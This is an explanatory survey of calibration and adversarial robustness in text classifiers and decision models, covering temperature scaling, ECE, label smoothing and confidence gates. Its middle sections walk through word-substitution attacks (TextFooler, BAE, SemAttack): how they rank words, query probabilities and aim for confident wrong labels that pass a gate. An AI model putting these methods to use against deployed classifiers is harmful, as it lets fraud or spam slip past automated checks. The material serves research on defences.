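# Prediction confidence and adversarial robustness in text classifiers

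## Confidence, attacks on text classifiers, and the cost of a confident error

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or route a customer's message to the billing department. Most classifiers return a probability along with the category, or label, and other software can use that probability to decide whether a person should look at the case. Some of the people who write the incoming text want it mislabeled. A fraudster wants a false claim approved, and a spammer wants a message to pass the filter. Researchers in adversarial robustness study how well classifiers handle text altered for that purpose, while those in calibration study whether the probabilities match how often the labels are correct. The two fields developed largely separately, but both are relevant wherever software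 acts on a label because its probability is high.

Services have also been using decision models since September 2026, when the company TypeSafe introduced one called Jev. A decision model is a language model that reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing a reply. Decision models are the current form of the text classifier. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that, unlike earlier classifiers, they let the caller supply a new set of answers with every request.

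### From scores to probabilities

A neural classifier first computes one raw score, called a logit, for each label. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$ and $K$ is the number of labels. The classifier outputs the most probable label, and the probability of that label is its confidence. According to *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026), decision models of the Jev type also compute one score for each option, apply a softmax to the scores, and return the most probable option.

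Suppose a review classifier computes a logit of 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 8 and 6 would give the same probabilities, because with two labels only the difference between the logits matters. The difference between the two highest logits is called the logit gap. A gap of 0 means a confidence of 0.50, a gap of 2 means 0.88, and a gap of 4 means 0.98. With more than two labels, the other labels also receive some of the probability, so the same gap gives somewhat less confidence.

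Engineers can change the confidence without changing the rest of the classifier by dividing all logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. In the example, $T = 2$ shrinks the gap from 2 to 1 and lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73, while $T = 0.5$ doubles the gap and raises the confidence to 0.98. The answer stays "positive" because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits. A very high temperature pushes the confidence towards $1/K$, and a temperature near zero pushes it towards 1. The level of confidence alone is therefore weak evidence about anything, since the same classifier, with the same labels and mistakes, can return 0.73 or 0.98 for the same review.

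### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, gives a confidence score its meaning. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Checking this requires a test set with known labels and a way of grouping the predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

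The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, computes for every bin $B_m$ the share of correct answers and the mean confidence, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a classifier might give 60 answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 51 are right, and 40 at 0.70, of which 28 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 51/60 = 0.85, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. In the second bin, accuracy is 28/40 = 0.70 and the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

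The ECE does not show that all the miscalibration in the example is in the high-confidence answers, which are the ones a system would act on. It also does not show the direction of the error, because it counts a gap the same way whether confidence is too high or too low. A low ECE does not imply skill either. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a useless classifier that calls every review positive at a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

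When a classifier's confidence is wrong, it is usually too high. Guo and colleagues traced this partly to the training objective, the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a classifier whenever it gives the correct label a probability below 1. Even after a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the penalty by raising its confidence. In one of their image experiments, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities on test data got worse.

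Their remedy was temperature scaling, which uses the single value of $T$ that gives the best likelihood on held-out examples. This cut the ECE from 8.02% to 4.11% on newsgroup articles and from 6.63% to 1.84% on film reviews with two labels. It changed almost nothing on Reuters news, where the ECE was already only 0.85%. The fitted temperature is typically above 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) observes, because it has to lower confidence.

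The text classifiers in that 2017 experiment were small by later standards, but newer models have the same problem. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained DeBERTa, a more recent pre-trained language model, to classify film reviews. Its average confidence was 97.08% and its accuracy 88.96%. The ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between these two figures, so it was at least 8%. Decision models can also be miscalibrated. *Jev-IDS* (2026), which applies Jev to detecting network intrusions, warns that a probability in the right format is not necessarily calibrated, and the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) still relies on temperature scaling, along with other corrections, for open decision models.

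Temperature scaling, as Guo and colleagues present it, assumes that the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution, but an attacker's text does not. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to hope that confidence might still help to reveal an attack. If a small change to an input can change the label the classifier assigns, the input lies close to the decision boundary, the border between the regions that the classifier assigns to different labels. The classifier's confidence should be lower there, but this has to be confirmed by measurement.

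### How a word-level attack proceeds

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier err, without changing the correct answer. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount. Words can't be changed this gradually, since there is nothing halfway between "good" and "decent", so most attacks on text search through substitutions.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, the standard example of an attack on text classifiers. TextFooler replaces the most influential words of a text with near-synonyms until the label changes. The attacker needs only a text that the classifier labels correctly and permission to query the classifier.

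The search starts by measuring how much each word influences the classifier's prediction. It deletes one word at a time from the original text and scores that word by how far the probability of the correct label drops. If the deletion flips the label, the search also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. It then ranks the words by score, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".

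The program then starts with the most influential word and looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms for it. It discards those with a different part of speech and uses a separate language model to filter out any that would change the meaning of the sentence too much. It sends the classifier one version of the text for each remaining candidate. If any of these versions change the label, the attack has succeeded, and the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, it keeps the substitution that lowered the probability of the correct label the most and repeats the procedure with the next word on the list.

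Jin and colleagues ran a word-substitution attack on BERT, a pre-trained language model that they had fine-tuned as a classifier. In one review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" was enough to change the predicted label. On short film reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. These reviews averaged 20 words, and the attack needed an average of 166 queries to the classifier. For reviews of about 215 words, it needed an average of 1,134.

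All those queries would be of little use if the classifier returned only its label, because an attacker would learn nothing from the attempts made before the label changed. With probabilities, the attacker can keep a substitution that lowers the correct label from 0.97 to 0.91 and discard one that leaves it at 0.97. Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributes by choosing the words to alter at random, with the substitution step and the share of altered words unchanged. BERT's accuracy after the attack was then 68.3% on film reviews instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on news topics instead of 12.5%. The random version still used probabilities to pick the substitutes, so the experiment measures only part of the probabilities' value to an attacker.

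This dependence can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Raina and colleagues point out that when a classifier's confidence is almost 1 on every input, or almost $1/K$ on every input, each deletion gives practically the same confidence, so the search has little to guide it. The attack may then fail even though adversarial examples exist.

TextFooler is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker can send inputs and read the returned probabilities but doesn't know the classifier's parameters. BAE, introduced by Garg and Ramakrishnan in *BAE: BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2020), is also a black-box attack. It blanks out part of the text and uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill such blanks, to propose words to replace or insert. These proposals fit the context better than entries from a list of synonyms, but they can reverse the meaning ("bad"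 fits wherever "good" does), so BAE also needs a similarity filter. Against BERT on Amazon reviews, replacement alone cut accuracy from 96.0% to 36.0%, and allowing insertions as well cut it to 11.0%.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses those gradients to find a promising shift in a word's numbers, then picks the permitted word whose numbers are closest to the shifted ones. On a five-class set of Yelp reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% while replacing fewer than 5% of the words.

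SemAttack minimizes the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the other labels. This difference becomes negative when the classifier favors a wrong label. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how far past the decision boundary the search should continue. In a two-label classifier, a wrong answer with a logit gap of 3 has a confidence of 0.95. An attacker with this kind of access can therefore aim for a confident error instead of accepting the first error found.

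Two studies used human annotators to check whether these attacks leave the correct answer unchanged. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 originals and their altered versions for each of two tasks. The labels agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs in a test of logical inference. Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators correctly identified the sentiment of 90% to 96% of original reviews, depending on the dataset, compared with 84% to 85% of those altered by BAE and 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler. Some of the attacks counted as successes therefore produced texts whose meaning had become doubtful to people too. This inflates the published figures, but by far less than the gap between 86% and 11.5%.

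### What the experiments count

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Researchers normally attack only the texts that the classifier already labels correctly, so the rate is the share of correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. If a classifier labels 860 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 745 of those, the success rate is 745/860, or 86.6%, and the adversarial accuracy is 115/1,000, or 11.5%. The two measures can rank models differently, because a classifier that is less accurate on ordinary text starts with fewer correct answers.

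*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reports a classifier's average confidence on successful adversarial texts, meaning its confidence when an attack has caused a wrong answer. Label smoothing, which trains a model on softened labels, reduced this confidence in the paper's experiments.

A detector gives every input a suspicion score, the simplest being 1 minus the classifier's confidence. Detection can be measured separately with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Suppose three clean texts have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two attacked texts have 0.90 and 0.70. The attacked text has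 the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one clean and one attacked text, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

Researchers can use the measure without choosing a threshold, but anyone who runs the detector has to choose one, and the share of alarms that are genuine depends on how rare attacks are. If a detector catches 90% of attacked texts and flags 10% of clean ones, and one text in 100 is an attack, only about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

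### When to act and when to ask

A confidence gate is a rule that acts on answers above a certain confidence and passes the rest to a person. The theory behind it is older than neural text classifiers. Chow (1957) put separate weights on errors, rejections and correct readings for machines that recognise printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting and the resulting tradeoff between errors and rejections.

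A system should act on an answer without review only if the chance of an error times its cost is below the cost of a review. If an error costs 10, a review costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and the reviewer is always right, then acting on an answer that is correct with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$. This is below 1 when $p$ is above 0.90, so the threshold is 0.90. With other error and review costs, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost, so a higher error cost or a lower review cost raises it.

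*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the example of a classifier that returns "billing, 0.97" to examine what a confidence score justifies. If 97 of 100 such answers are right, acting on them costs 0.30 each on average, so paying 1 for a review would waste money. If only half are right, acting costs 5 on average and a review would be cheaper, but the gate still acts because its decision depends only on the reported 0.97.

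Too little confidence does less damage than too much. At worst, the gate sends a reviewer an answer that is certain to be right, for an unnecessary loss of 1. With too much confidence, the gate can pass an answer that is certain to be wrong. The loss is then 10 instead of the 1 for a review, which is 9 more than necessary.

Even modest miscalibration can eliminate the gate's whole benefit. With the earlier classifier, whose ECE is 0.06, the 60 answers at 0.95 pass, but 9 of them are wrong, and those errors cost 90. The 40 answers at 0.70 go to review and cost 40. The total is 130, compared with 100 for sending all 100 cases to a person. The rule assumes that the probabilities are the true ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and the survey *Machine Learning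 with a Reject Option* (2021) calls it inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data.

Attackers make this worse because they choose the inputs on which the confidence score is wrong. A classifier might be perfectly calibrated on ordinary text, so that its answers at 0.97 are right 97% of the time. If attackers then add texts that are mislabeled at 0.97, and these make up a little over 7% of the answers at that level, accuracy there drops below 0.90 and acting costs more than reviewing, even though the classifier still reports 0.97.

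Operators of decision models use confidence gates. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a banking example in which the software defers to a person when confidence is below 0.5 and approves a transfer when it is above 0.9. In the paper's own tests, wrong decisions got past a gate under attack. The paper also describes an attacker who lowers the confidence of correct answers until the gate sends them to a person. The only harm in those cases is that someone has to review each answer.

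## Theory: what label smoothing does to probabilities, and what confidence says about robustness

A temperature changes a classifier's confidence after training. Label smoothing acts earlier, by changing the output that the classifier learns to produce. Ordinary training uses hard targets, with probability 1 for the true label and 0 for all the others. Smoothing takes a fraction $\alpha$ of that probability and spreads it equally over all $K$ labels, including the true one. The new target is

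$$q_{\text{true}} = (1-\alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad q_{\text{other}} = \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Label smoothing began as a way to improve accuracy in image classification and later spread to speech recognition and translation. The formula alone isn't enough to determine whether it also makes a classifier harder to attack.

### The output that smoothing trains towards

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the target $q$ and the classifier's output $p$, which splits into two parts:

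$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k \;=\; -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k \;+\; \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The first part doesn't depend on the classifier, and the second is never negative. Since $\ln t \le t-1$, the sum $\sum_k q_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$ is at most $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)$, which is 0 because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Equality requires $p_k = q_k$ for every label, so the loss is lowest when the output equals the smoothed target.

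Under a softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. The best logit gap is therefore $\ln(q_{\text{true}}/q_{\text{other}})$, or $\ln\bigl(1 + K(1-\alpha)/\alpha\bigr)$. Yang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.45$ for their text classifiers, which gives these values:

| Number of labels | Target for the true label | Target for each other label | Logit gap |
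|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.225 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.6625 | 0.1125 | 1.77 |

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) rewrites the hard-target and smoothed losses in terms of the gaps between the correct logit and the others. For two labels and a gap of $M$, the hard-target loss is $\ln(1+e^{-M})$, which keeps falling as $M$ grows, so no gap is best. Smoothing adds $\frac{\alpha}{2}M$, which keeps rising. At $\alpha = 0.45$, the smoothed loss is lowest, at 0.53, for a gap of 1.24. It is higher for a gap of 4 (0.92), where the model gives the correct label 98% probability, than for a gap of 0 (0.69), where it gives each label 50%.

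Real networks come close to this optimum. Fu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and recorded the approximate range of the logits. Without smoothing, the logits ranged from about −5 to 15. With smoothing, they spanned about 5.1 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 2.5 at 0.5 and 0.78 at 0.9, where the formula predicts gaps of 4.5, 2.4 and 0.75.

The targets apply only to training examples, and confidence varies on new inputs. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that light smoothing improved calibration on new inputs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, $\alpha = 0.05$ lowered the ECE from 0.150 to 0.024, about as much as temperature scaling did. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ECE fell from 0.071 to 0.035 on the larger ImageNet dataset and from 0.056 to 0.019 in English-to-German translation.

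A smoothing value of 0.45 has a much stronger effect. If a two-label classifier is right on 95% of new reviews with an average confidence of 0.775, its ECE is at least 0.175 because it is under-confident. A system that sends reviews with confidence below 0.90 to a person would send nearly all of them until someone lowered the threshold or corrected the temperature.

### Adversarial label smoothing

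Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proposed a variant that gives $1-\alpha$ to the true label and $\alpha$ to the label to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability. This target produces the highest loss of all targets that leave at least $1-\alpha$ on the true label, which is why it is called "adversarial". The method changes only the targets and adds no attacked inputs to the training data.

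As training raises the probability of the least likely label, another wrong label becomes the least likely and receives the $\alpha$ instead. The loss is lowest when the wrong labels all have equal probability, with $1-\alpha$ on the true label and $\alpha/(K-1)$ on each of the others. At $\alpha = 0.45$, the model is trained towards a top probability of 0.55 whatever the number of labels. With two labels, this corresponds to a logit gap of 0.20, compared with 1.24 for standard smoothing.

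Values of $\alpha$ are not always comparable between papers. Goibert and Dohmatob define standard smoothing as spreading $\alpha$ over the wrong labels only. With two labels, $\alpha = 0.45$ gives the correct label a target of 0.55 under their definition and 0.775 under Yang and colleagues'.

### Why confidence alone does not fix robustness

A temperature $T$ does not change the order of the logits, so the predicted label for any given input is the same at every temperature. Whether an altered text is an adversarial example depends only on the edit, the correct label and the predicted label. Temperature affects none of these, so the set of adversarial examples stays the same.

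Logits of (2, 0) give a confidence of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.99995 at 0.2, and 0.55 at 10. Raina and colleagues applied extreme temperatures to their film-review classifier, producing one version with an average confidence of 50.00007% and another with 99.98%. Both were exactly as accurate as the original. An attack's search may do worse on such versions, which is why they use temperature to test robustness claims, but all the versions misclassify the same altered texts.

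Temperature scaling can therefore repair a classifier's calibration without removing any adversarial examples. A change in training can improve both calibration and robustness, but the better calibration cannot cause the better robustness. With two labels, temperature scaling also doesn't change how texts rank by confidence, so it can't make confidence better at detecting attacks.

### The gap and how far an edit can move it

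What does matter is the size of the logit gap compared with how far a permitted edit can reduce it. Let $g(x)$ be the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, the same difference that SemAttack drives below zero. Let $S(x)$ be all the versions of a text $x$ that the rules of the attack permit. The classifier withstands every permitted edit exactly when

$$g(x) \;>\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} \bigl[\,g(x) - g(x')\,\bigr].$$

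The right-hand side is the classifier's sensitivity on that text, meaning the largest drop an attacker can cause in the gap. Dividing the logits by $T$ divides both sides by $T$.

This condition does not require gradients or small changes, so it applies to words as well as pixels, but it is hard to check. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes for each word has 1,000 versions with one word changed and more than 142 million with exactly three changed. A practical attack tries only a tiny fraction of these, so its failure does not prove that the condition holds.

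For example, suppose a linear classifier adds up a weight for each word, and the total is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". A review contains "superb" (1.5), "moving" (0.8) and "overlong" (−0.3), so the total is 2.0 and the classifier's confidence is 0.88. An attacker can replace these words with "splendid" (0.4), "touching" (0.1) and "lengthy" (−0.9), which lower the total by 1.1, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively. Any two swaps lower the total by at most 1.8 and leave the label unchanged, but all three lower it by 2.4 and change the label to "negative".

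Halving every weight reduces the gap to 1.0 and the confidence to 0.73. Two swaps now lower the gap by at most 0.9 and three lower it by 1.2, so the same attacks succeed and fail as before. Now consider a classifier that gives synonyms more similar weights: 0.7 for "superb" and 0.6 for "splendid", 0.6 for "moving" and 0.5 for "touching", and −0.1 for "overlong" and −0.2 for "lengthy". Its gap is 1.2, and its confidence is 0.77, lower than the original's 0.88. But because the synonyms' weights are so close, swaps can lower the gap by at most 0.3, and none of the permitted edits can flip the prediction.

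Smoothing can therefore help only if it reduces sensitivity by a larger factor than it reduces the gap. For example, if it lowers the gap on a text from 4 to 1.24, it must also shrink the largest possible fall in the gap by more than 69% to make that text safer.

Goibert and Dohmatob work this out for a simple statistical model in which a linear classifier has to tell two classes apart. Feature $j$ follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_j^2$ around $\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other, and the attacker may shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. If the classifier has weights $w_j$, its accuracy under the best possible attack is

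$$\Psi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j\mu_j - \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 w_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Doubling all the weights doubles the numerator and the denominator, so the accuracy doesn't move. Changing their proportions does move it. Take two features with means of 1 and 0.25 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Equal weights are best on clean data, with 86.8% accuracy, but an attack of strength 0.25 brings that down to 74.9%. Weights in the ratio 4 to 1 give 85.4% on clean data and 77.2% under attack. The most robust classifier ignores any feature whose mean is no larger than the attacker's reach, since the attacker can cancel its signal.

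In simulations with 10 and 100 features, classifiers trained with adversarial label smoothing withstood attacks better than the classifier that is optimal on clean data, especially for small $\alpha$. This advantage has been shown only in simulation, because no closed form was found for the smoothed weights. The formula for accuracy under attack has been proved.

### The arguments from image research

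Goibert and Dohmatob make a more general argument about the decision boundary. Smoothing penalizes large logit gaps on correct answers and increases the penalty for badly wrong ones. They argue that this pushes the boundary into regions with few examples, roughly midway between the classes, which leaves a wider margin around each input. The argument assumes that distance in the input space limits the attacker, as it usually does in image attacks.

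They also argue that smoothing makes the logits less responsive to changes in the pixels, but their reasoning is flawed. Their condition for a successful attack compares the attack's strength with 1 divided by the difference between the gradients of two logits, but the numerator should be the gap between those logits. With the numerator fixed at 1, shrinking all the logits would look like a defence, which contradicts their own result for linear classifiers.

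Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, keep the gap in the formula. If the logits change approximately linearly around an image, the smallest change per pixel that turns the correct label $y$ into another label $\bar{y}$ is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_{\bar{y}}}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_{\bar{y}} \rVert_1}.$$

The denominator sums how strongly each pixel moves the two logits apart. The paper used the formula to study adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. This training was expected to widen the logit gap, but it shrank it. The gradients shrank even more, so the ratio rose. Label smoothing also shrinks the gap, so the paper examined whether it would shrink the gradients too.

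Label smoothing alone didn't shrink the gradients enough to improve robustness. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the collapse of the gap completely offset the fall in the gradients, and robustness got slightly worse. Networks with $\alpha$ at 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95 all had 0% accuracy under a white-box attack, although they labeled more than 99% of the clean images correctly. Adding random noise to the training images gave about 11% accuracy under attack without smoothing and 79% with $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with 93% for adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that smoothing controls the network's behaviour only on images like the training images, and that noise extends this control to the area around them.

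This evidence depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, one network with label smoothing and noise kept 53.9% accuracy when the attack maximized the cross-entropy, but only 40.7% when it targeted the logits directly. The adversarially trained network kept 46% to 47% under both attacks.

Fu and colleagues give the strongest reason for doubt. Their CIFAR-10 network with $\alpha = 0.9$ and no added noise kept 74.8% accuracy under a standard attack of 20 gradient steps. An attack with an adaptive step size cut that to 6.9%, and one with better starting points cut it to 0.15%. They also tested the smoothed network on adversarial images made by attacking an ordinary network. It labeled only 8.2% of them correctly, while two adversarially trained networks each scored 85% or more. That test didn't use the smoothed network's gradients, so its result shows that there were still plenty of adversarial examples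 nearby and smoothing had only made them hard to find. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reaches a similar view using a training method built to fail in this way, in which smoothing distorts the gradients that an attack follows.

These results show a limitation of the ratio, which uses only the slope at the original image. If a network is almost flat there but steep a short distance away, the ratio can be large even though the boundary is close.

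Müller and colleagues studied the layer just before the logits. Each label has a vector of weights, called its template, and the label's logit roughly measures how close the input's representation is to that template. Smoothing pushes a training example's representation close to the template of its own class and equally far from the templates of all other classes. In their plots, examples of the same class formed a broad cluster after ordinary training and a tight one after smoothing. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced this and found that similar classes also moved further apart.

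Tight, well-separated clusters may make a classifier harder to attack, depending on how far an edit moves the representation relative to the gap between clusters. Müller and colleagues were studying calibration and the transfer of knowledge between networks, not attacks. Their plots also show the clusters spreading towards the centre on new images, so clusters that are tight in training may not be as tight on other data.

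### From pixels to words

The ratio of gap to gradient transfers to text worse than any other part of the image theory. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with an attacker who could change each pixel by about 3% of its range, it predicted 55.0% accuracy under attack, and the measured accuracy was 55.6% to 56.2%. On MNIST, where the attacker could change each pixel by 30%, it predicted 56.7%, and the measured accuracy was above 95%. Replacing words is more like the MNIST attack because it changes each affected position a lot, though it affects few positions, so the gradient at the original word may be a poor guide to the effect of the substitute. Raina and colleagues note that gradients with respect to text are not strictly defined and are only a proxy for discrete edits.

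The argument about the boundary also applies here, but less strongly. A wide margin helps against word substitutions only if the classifier places synonyms close together. Label smoothing softens the target for each training text but uses no information about synonyms. Whether the classifier treats "superb" and "splendid" alike depends on the training texts and on what the language model had already learned about the words.

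The geometry of the clusters is less restrictive when there are few labels. Requiring each cluster to be equally far from all wrong templates is a real constraint with ten classes, but with two, as in most sentiment tests, the condition is always true because there is only one wrong template.

Shafahi and colleagues' positive results relied on random noise, which has no direct counterpart in text. One could add noise to the numbers that represent each word, or swap in random synonyms during training. Methods that alter the word representations have had limited success as defences. Raina and colleagues report the usual explanation, that such changes don't resemble real attacks on text.

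The image networks in these studies also learned from scratch, while BERT and its successors are pre-trained and then fine-tuned. Fine-tuned models can become over-confident too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on questions whose answers it already knew. Accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, while confidence kept rising. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that label smoothing improved the calibration of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but did much less for the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. They argue that a small model choosing among a very large vocabulary is less able to become over-confident. A classifier with two or four labels doesn't have that restriction.

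Label smoothing should therefore make text classifiers less confident, for reasons that apply to any kind of input. The theory does not establish whether it also makes them less sensitive to word changes. Yang and colleagues tested this on BERT and left a theoretical explanation to future work.

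## Measurements: whether easily attacked inputs are also badly calibrated

Calibration and robustness could be connected in several ways, and each needs its own evidence. A classifier might be over-confident on the inputs that are easiest to attack. Attacks might worsen calibration on the texts they alter. Training a classifier to be better calibrated might also make it harder to attack, and this possibility matters most to anyone choosing a model. Researchers have measured all of these, but the evidence is uneven, and the most careful study used images rather than text.

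### Ten groups of images

An input close to the decision boundary should get low confidence, but neural networks are often over-confident. Qin and colleagues therefore expected networks to be badly calibrated on images that are easy to attack. They tested this with one network each for CIFAR-10 (91.4% test accuracy), CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and ImageNet (77.7%).

A white-box attack searched for the smallest pixel change that would give each test image a different label. The size of that change was the image's robustness score. The attack always found a change, so every image had a score. The images were then ranked by score and split into ten equal groups, each with 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. The altered images were used only for this ranking, and accuracy, confidence and ECE were all measured on the originals.

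On all three datasets, accuracy and average confidence both rose from the least robust group to the most robust one, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally larger for easily attacked images, while the ECE of the most robust images was close to zero. ImageNet followed this trend, except that its least robust group was relatively well calibrated. This is a problem for Qin and colleagues' hypothesis, which predicts the worst calibration in that group. They suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting, but they did not test this.

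They also trained each network five times from different random starting weights and measured how much the probabilities for the same image varied across the five runs. The variance was much higher for easily attacked images on all three datasets. High confidence on such an image therefore depends partly on the random starting weights.

The robustness score measures the distance to any change of label, including a change from a wrong label to the right one, which limits how far the result applies to attacks. The CIFAR-10 network got about 860 of its 10,000 test images wrong, and wrong answers near the boundary count as easily attacked. The low accuracy in the bottom groups therefore reflects errors the network makes without an attacker, and an attack success rate leaves those errors out.

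Grouping inputs by how easily they are attacked can still show miscalibration that the overall ECE misses. Suppose a two-label classifier gives 1,000 images a confidence of 0.90 and gets 900 of them right, so its ECE is zero. If it is right on 98% of the 500 robust images and 82% of the 500 easily attacked ones, its confidence is 8 points too low for the robust images and 8 points too high for the others. No temperature can correct both groups, because all the images have the same logit gap and would get the same new confidence. To correct both, the classifier would have to learn to distinguish robust images from easily attacked ones.

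### More smoothing for easily attacked examples

Qin and colleagues tried to train networks to make this distinction using Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing (AR-AdaLS), which smooths the labels of easily attacked training images more than those of robust ones.

The procedure starts by attacking the training images and a separate set of validation images, ranking each set by robustness and splitting it into ten groups. Confidence would be no use for ranking the training images, since a network can become almost 100% confident on all of them. Training begins with hard targets. After each pass through the training data, the program compares average confidence with accuracy in each validation group and adjusts the target for the matching training group:

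$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \eta\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r\bigr)$$

Here $t_r$ is the target probability of the true label in group $r$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The target falls if the network is over-confident on a group and rises if it is under-confident. The program keeps $t_r$ between $1/K$ and 1 and divides the remaining probability equally among the wrong labels. The next pass uses the new targets.

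For example, with $\eta = 0.005$, the target for a group with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80 drops by 0.0005. If the difference stayed the same for 200 passes, the target would end at 0.90, which for ten labels corresponds to a smoothing fraction $\alpha$ of 0.11. In practice the adjustments shrink as confidence approaches accuracy. The finished network classifies new images without any attack or ranking.

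The table gives the ECE in percent for several methods. The corrupted images have noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage, but no adversarial changes. "One group" means that the program adjusts the smoothing in the same way but without using robustness.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
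| Uniform label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Comparing one group with ten isolates the effect of the robustness ranking, which helped in every column. Accuracy hardly changed. The best uniform smoothing fractions were 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on CIFAR-100, far below the 0.45 that Yang and colleagues used on text.

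Other methods sometimes did as well as adaptive smoothing or better. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.80% on CIFAR-10, close to that of adaptive smoothing, but a worse 4.26% on CIFAR-100. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, had 1.69% on CIFAR-100. Averaging the predictions of five ordinary networks gave 4.2% on corrupted ImageNet images, compared with 6.9% for a single network trained with adaptive smoothing. Computing the ranking accurately also takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-100, attacking an ordinary network once before training gave an ECE of 2.6%, and repeating the attacks during training lowered it to 2.3%.

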